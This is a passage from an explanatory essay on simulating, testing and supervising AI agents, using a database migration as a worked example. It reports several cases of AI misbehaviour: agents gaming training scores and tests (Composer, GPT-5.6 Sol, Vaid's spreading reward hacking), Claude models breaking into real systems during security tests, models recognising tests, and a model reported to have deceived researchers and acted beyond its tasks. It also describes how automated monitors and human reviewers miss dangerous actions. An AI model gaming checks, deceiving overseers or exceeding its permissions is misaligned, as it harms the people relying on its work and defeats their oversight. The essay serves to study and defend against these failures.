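*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) compares forecasts from simulation with what happened after release. OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write its own. Another model then counted various kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a failure forecast at 10 in 100,000 might really occur about 7 or 15 times in 100,000.

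Some errors were much larger. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that one form of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 was 21 times as common as they had forecast, mainly because the simulation imitated the model's tools imperfectly. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. But they were closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 cases where the rate of misbehaviour had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the cases developers most need to know about before release.

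The method resembles replaying recorded driving data, because the new model adds one reply to an older model's conversation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating more of the conversation. Simulating more could help with a migration, where a wrong decision at step 20 affects most of the later steps. The method also can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

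For coding agents, OpenAI also had to simulate the tools, since rerunning old commands on live systems could do damage, so it had another model make up the tools' responses. At first, a judge could usually tell these runs from real ones. When OpenAI gave the simulating model the original run, the files as they were at the time and a store of past responses, the judge did little better than guess. This is encouraging for companies whose agents depend on outside services that they can't copy. But the simulation relied on 120,000 records of earlier agent work, which a company new to agents wouldn't have.

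People are harder to simulate than tools. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play airline or shop customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 AI models play the customers in the same tasks. The same agent served both groups, and it succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with the simulated customers.

Most of the general-purpose models were easier customers for the agent than people were. They were more polite, gave their details all at once and seldom complained. Nearly a third of the messages people wrote were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o. If the 14-point difference comes from vagueness and impatience that simulated customers don't show, more practice with them won't remove it, and an agent that satisfies all of them could still fail about one real customer in seven.

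Simulation can also underestimate an agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of the shopping tasks with people in four countries. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated attempts, it succeeded in only 39% with American participants. But on tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded in 31%. The researchers had picked those tasks because of the failures, so bad luck in the simulation probably explains some of the improvement. Luck can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because 60% was already below the agent's average.

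Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Among Americans, the agent succeeded in 51% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested its agent on only one kind of simulated customer would not discover these differences.

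Both studies used people playing a role, and Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to coding or research. But Jackson and colleagues see the same problem in coding. They say the user is the hardest part of a coding agent's environment to model, so they also train Composer on how real users respond to it.

### When the agent satisfies the score instead of the purpose

An automatic score can be wrong even when the simulation is accurate. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, software checked whether the company's records ended up in the expected state. The human customers considered 71% of the conversations the software marked as failed to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successful to be failures or only partial successes. The customers may sometimes have been mistaken, since they could not see the records. But an agent trained on that score would learn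 to produce the expected records, whether or not customers were satisfied. Some work, such as the judgment tasks on which agents did badly in METR's November tests, has no good automatic score.

Training also rewards any trick that raises the score. Jackson and colleagues at first ignored attempts in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The engineers corrected both faults in the scoring. They argue that cheating is easier to spot with real users, who complain, than in a simulation, where the cheating model just gets a higher score.

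Cheating can make test results almost impossible to interpret. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking the task's rules instead of solving the problem. The model's 50% horizon depended mainly on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
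|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It makes sense for the company with the migration to count cheating as failure, since a faked migration is worth nothing, but it can count only the cheating that somebody detects. METR found it reassuring that this model's misbehaviour was fairly overt, and said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

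Undetected cheating would also undermine the 3/*p* rule. If the agent had faked 30 of 3,000 apparently clean runs, its true failure rate in the test would be at least 1%, ten times the 0.1% limit implied by the rule. Driving has a similar problem in principle, since Waymo's software could learn to get high ratings from its critic without driving well. But a forged check can look just like a genuine one, which makes it harder to recognise than a simulated collision.

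### When the boundary of a simulation fails

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the test environment connected. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

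At first, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as an operational failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. But in September, after a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

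A simulated car cannot hit a real pedestrian, however badly engineers configure the simulator, but a software agent's practice can affect real systems. A practice database is useful because it accepts the same commands as the real one, so a command sent to the real one by mistake will work there too.

The incidents were also rare enough that a large test could miss them. The three that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, a test of 3,000 runs would have an 88% chance of containing no such runs. The true chance is uncertain, because four of the six runs came from a single exercise.

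A model that believes it is in a simulation may also behave differently from one that knows it is in real use. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 identified some traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time, but mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. Anthropic had the same problem when it tested whether newer models had improved. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such action only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the result doesn't establish what they would do in a real system. Anthropic calls designing tests that represent real use an open research problem.

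### Which work is easier to simulate than driving

The argument that agents can be practised and tested in simulation is strong for some kinds of agent work and weak for others. The table compares several kinds with driving, where engineers can model the vehicle well but sensors and people only imperfectly.

| Work | What a copy reproduces | What it leaves out | Compared with driving |
|---|---|---|---|
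| Fixing well-tested code, converting files | The programs, the data and most of the scoring | Unusual cases that nobody included | Much easier |
| Changing a live service | The company's own programs | Heavy traffic and other companies' systems | Easier, but incomplete |
| Customer service | Records and company rules | Vague, impatient and varied customers | Harder |
| Trading or negotiating | Past prices and messages | Rivals who adapt to the agent | Harder |
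| Choosing a research direction | Documents and data | The result, which may take months | Harder, with no quick score |

Customers are harder to simulate than pedestrians because they can say anything, and one misunderstanding can change the rest of the conversation. Pedestrians can move only so far in a few seconds, and Waymo has recorded millions of them. Markets are even harder to simulate, since traders who notice an agent's habits will exploit them, and past prices don't show how traders would respond to a new agent.

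A forecaster should therefore expect agents to become reliable sooner in coding and data work than in jobs that depend on other people. Many jobs contain both kinds of work. In the overnight migration, the agent can practise the 197 reversible steps and the command that deletes the old database almost perfectly on copies. It can rehearse the technical side of switching customers over, but it can't reproduce the orders that thousands of them will place during the switch. It can also practise sending the notices to a dummy mailbox, but that won't show whether customers will understand them.

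## Decide how much an agent may do unreviewed

Because the steps of the overnight migration differ so much, the company can decide what the agent may do and who checks it for each kind of step, rather than allowing or forbidding all unattended work.

### Levels for drivers and for users

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. A level 4 car, such as a Waymo taxi, needs no driver under stated conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere.

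*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the user's role. It illustrates the levels with one request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarizes a report on request |
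| 2 | Collaborator | Both edit the plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences, but the user cannot take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or approval for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone to the end, and the user can only read its log or switch it off |

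The level numbers on the two scales don't correspond. SAE's levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the car can drive, while Feng's levels don't depend on where the agent operates. An agent at Feng's level 5 could be confined to a sealed test machine, one of the few settings where Feng and colleagues think that level might be justified. A Waymo taxi, which contacts remote staff for help when it is stuck, is closest to Feng's level 4.

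All five versions of the research agent use the same model and tools. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. So if a company approves every action its agent takes, a forecaster can't infer that the agent needs that much oversight.

They propose finding out how much help an agent needs by running it first with no human involvement, then adding human help until it reaches a chosen success rate. The company could do this on copies of its database. If the agent completes 90% of practice migrations alone and 99% when an employee approves its plan, reviewing the plan is worth the employee's time.

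### An agent's permissions as its operating domain

A car's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself. Waymo's covers mapped streets in 13 areas and currently excludes freeways. An agent's equivalent is its permissions, which set the files, databases and services it can reach and what it may do with each. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates permission from autonomy. On its scale from A0 to A4, an agent at A3 acts without approval, but only within a "bounded authority envelope".

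Permissions restrict an agent more reliably than instructions do. An agent can forget or misread "do not change the live database", as several of the agents that deleted data did. If the company gives the agent a read-only login to that database, it cannot change anything through that login. The company can also set permissions more finely than Waymo can map where its cars may drive, for example by table, amount of money or time of day.

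The edge of an agent's domain can be hard to see. It's easy to tell when a street is outside Waymo's map, but a Windows file-system link took Claude Code from its test copy into real files.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may run. Each certificate would cover one set of tools in one environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing either, for example by adding a tool that can alter a database. California made a similar distinction when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, uses Feng's levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

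### How much people let agents do

In 2025, most companies let their agents take only a few steps alone. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed the builders of 86 agents in regular or pilot use. Where builders reported the number of steps, 68% of agents took at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of 20 case studies, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox.

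Coding agents had more freedom. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users who knew their subject well got about 12 actions per instruction, while novices got five. The study left out runs with no user present, so it understates how much agents do alone.

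In its February study of how people use agents, Anthropic estimated that 80% of its customers' agent actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% involved a person in some way.

By the second half of 2026, the busiest agents did more than anyone could read. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Researchers still often stepped in on the longer tasks, so they had moved from checking actions to redirecting the work.

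Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action by default. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a separate AI check would approve or block actions instead, for new sessions on individual and team plans. Before the change, a quarter of sessions with a user present already began in a mode that skipped permission requests altogether.

### Why approving every action fails

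Developers of self-driving cars learned early that people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails. Around 2013, Google let employees use cars that drove themselves on freeways if they kept watching the road. Cameras in the cars recorded some of them using their phones and one asleep. Google gave up on driver assistance and concentrated on cars that need no driver. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone.

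People who approve an agent's actions have the same difficulty. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many were clicking by reflex. That figure alone is weak evidence, because if only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them.

Anthropic's experiment is more convincing. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent and told them they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, a request on the screen showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

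The testers were working on an unfamiliar project and had nothing to lose, so an employee guarding her own company's database would probably do better. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. But the decline over a session is consistent with the experience with drivers, and it is a problem for anyone who plans to approve 200 steps in a night, because the request to switch customers over would come after 179 others.

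Even when only a few steps need approval, review achieves little if the reviewer just glances at them. A reviewer who catches 17% of the errors in the three irreversible steps would save the company about $100 per migration, compared with $540 for one who catches 90%.

People appear to look harder at larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This suggests that they read the plans, though some may have rejected sound ones because they preferred another approach. Plans also come early in a run, and Wang and colleagues found that the mistakes behind failed runs tend to happen early. Twenty minutes spent reviewing the agent's rules for which accounts are closed should therefore prevent more damage than the same time spent approving commands at 3 a.m.

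### Automated checks and shared mistakes

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, and its performance did not decline during a session. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read files go ahead unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, because users can review them through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to a second AI model, which decides whether the user has authorised them.

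The check does less well on subtler cases. Anthropic collected 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user wanted, and an early version of the check let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for instance, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

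A model that checks an agent's actions can repeat the agent's mistakes. To make this less likely, Anthropic shows the checking model only the user's messages and the agent's actions, leaving out the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. This way, the agent can't persuade the checking model that a deletion is safe. When Anthropic included the omitted text, the checking model caught fewer unsafe actions.

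A second reviewer helps much less when it tends to miss the same things as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have helped very little. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the human testers caught six of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the check blocked. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Together they would have stopped just under 90% of the commands, compared with 89% for the check alone.

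Even good reviewing may fail to stop a problem from spreading when several agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and agents could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. They could report the fault, submit correct code that failed, or cheat.

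When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that found a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that found only honest work.

Vaid also added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, although nearly every example was labelled "rejected". The reviewer did not share the agents' fault, but it blocked only the code. Agents could still see in the record how the cheats worked, and every honest solution there had failed the test.

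The company can apply this if it uses several agents for one migration. It should repair the faulty test and remove rejected work from the shared record so that other agents cannot copy it. Warnings from honest agents also help. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and two after a second warning. Handing the work to a fresh agent may also help. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and 32% for agents that had seen an empty record.

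The result depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the study doesn't show how often such cheating starts in ordinary work.

### Models held back for their conduct

An operator also depends on what the developer decides to release. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions outside its assigned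 tasks. In July, OpenAI had disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused internal use of a long-running model over unwanted behaviour, then restored limited use under closer monitoring.

People had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help. So a model can become more capable and less trustworthy at the same time, and a company should not automatically give a new version the old one's permissions. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

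California suspended Cruise's permits after a collision on a public street, whereas OpenAI acted on the results of its own tests before customers had the model. Acting before release is better, but OpenAI also chose the standard and judged whether the model met it, so customers have to trust a company that loses money by delaying a release.

### Five decisions, in order

*It's time to be right*, an essay by Marc Brooker of Amazon Web Services, sorts agents by how frequent and how serious their errors are. Almost nobody will use an agent whose errors are frequent and serious. Frequent but trivial errors are acceptable for rough work, such as a one-off script. If errors are rare but serious, only experts who can find and repair them will get much value from the agent. Everyone can use an agent whose errors are rare and minor.

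The overnight migration belongs with the experts. Although the company cannot lower the model's error rate tonight, it can make many of the errors less serious.

**Limiting the domain** comes first because it protects the company without requiring anybody's attention. Pan and colleagues describe one team whose agent could only read the live system and write bug reports for engineers. Other teams tested every change in a sandbox before it reached customers, or released agents to their own employees first, where mistakes did less harm and an expert was nearby.

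**Irreversible steps should require approval.** The company should list these steps in advance, because an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are important, as Feng and colleagues point out. It can then withhold the login for each step until an employee releases it. The employee needs to see evidence as well as the command, such as the number of accounts in each database and a list of those that don't match.

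**Sampling the rest.** An employee could review 20 of the 197 reversible steps, chosen at random, in 40 minutes. If the run contains two errors, she has only a 19% chance of finding at least one. Sampling therefore does little to protect tonight's migration, but it is a good way to learn how often the agent errs. After 15 migrations she will have reviewed 300 steps. If she has found no errors, the 3/*p* rule would put the error rate below 1%, provided the databases were varied enough.

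The choice has to be random. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had an AI judge send doubtful results to experts, but also checked a random share of the results the judge was confident about. Without those random checks, they would not have discovered the errors the judge missed.

**The company should set conditions for stopping the agent.** Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the run if no user is present. The company can add other conditions, such as two failed attempts to fix a mismatch between the two databases. Separate software should enforce them, because an agent often continues despite evidence that it has made a mistake.

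**An agent's permissions should widen as its record grows.** It takes 300 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%. A firm that migrates ten customers' databases a night could collect those runs in a month, but a firm that migrates one a week would need almost six years. The smaller firm will have to rely on rehearsals and other firms' results, or keep requiring approval.

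The agent's record also applies only to the version that produced it. One team told Pan and colleagues that newer models could break a working agent, and it kept old models running alongside the updates. After changing the model, the company should repeat its rehearsals before restoring the agent's full permissions. After a serious error, it should withdraw the permission involved until somebody has found the cause, as California did with freeways.

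### A plan for the migration

The table applies these decisions to each kind of step.

| Kind of step | What the agent may do | Review | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the old tables | Read them, with no way to send data outside | None | It can't change anything, and it can't leak what it reads |
| Decide the conversion rules | Propose them | An employee approves the plan | Mistakes start early, and every later step builds on them |
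| Write the programs and copy the data | Change only the new database | Automatic tests, plus a random sample | The company can delete the new database and start again |
| Compare the databases and fix mismatches | Change only the new database | Software that the agent didn't write and can't alter | The agent's own test could repeat its mistake |
| Switch customers over | Nothing until an employee releases the login | An employee studies the comparison, then allows 1% of customers first | New orders soon make it costly to go back |
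| Notify customers | Write a draft | An employee reads it and sends it | Nobody can recall a message |
| Delete the old copy | Nothing | An employee deletes it a month later | It is the company's best protection against errors found late |

The agent is at Feng's level 3 while it settles the rules, because it leads and the employee corrects it. It is at level 4 for most of the night, then drops to level 1 for the notices, where it only helps with the wording.

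The plan takes about an hour and a half of an employee's time: 20 minutes for the conversion rules, 40 for the sample and ten for each irreversible step. Approving everything would take six hours and forty minutes. Under this plan, the migration no longer finishes in one night. The agent stops before the switch, the employee reviews the comparison in the morning, and customers move the following evening while somebody is awake to watch for failed orders.

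If the agent does well, the company should relax the reviews that take the most time and protect the least. It could cut the sample from 20 steps to five, then skip the plan review for kinds of database the agent has often handled. It should keep requiring approval for the switch much longer. The company may never have a reason to let the agent delete the old copy, because an employee can do that in a minute and the delay costs only a month's storage.

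### Is the expansion like driving's?

Agents have spread first where mistakes do little harm, much as Waymo began in suburbs that were easy to drive in. In February, Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for almost half of its customers' agent actions, and that no other field accounted for more than a few percent. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 52% of deployed agents served a company's own employees.

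The work has since become more varied. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Running live software is riskier than editing a file, so some of this growth is comparable to self-driving cars moving onto busier roads.

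But most agents have expanded in a different order from Waymo's taxis. Waymo removed the driver in one small area and then added areas. Coding agents were available for almost any project from the start, with a person approving each action, and users have gradually reduced their supervision. These agents are closer to the driver-assistance systems carmakers sell, which work on many roads as long as the driver keeps watching. Both carry the risk that people will stop paying attention before the system is good enough to run unsupervised. The agents in Pan's case studies are more like Waymo's taxis because they follow fixed sequences of tasks and have narrow permissions.

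Nobody controls how quickly agents are deployed the way regulators do for self-driving cars. Waymo needed permits to expand, whereas Anthropic changed the default level of review for its individual and team customers with one announcement and a week's notice. Each user can also let an agent do more unreviewed by changing a setting, without showing anyone that its earlier runs went well.
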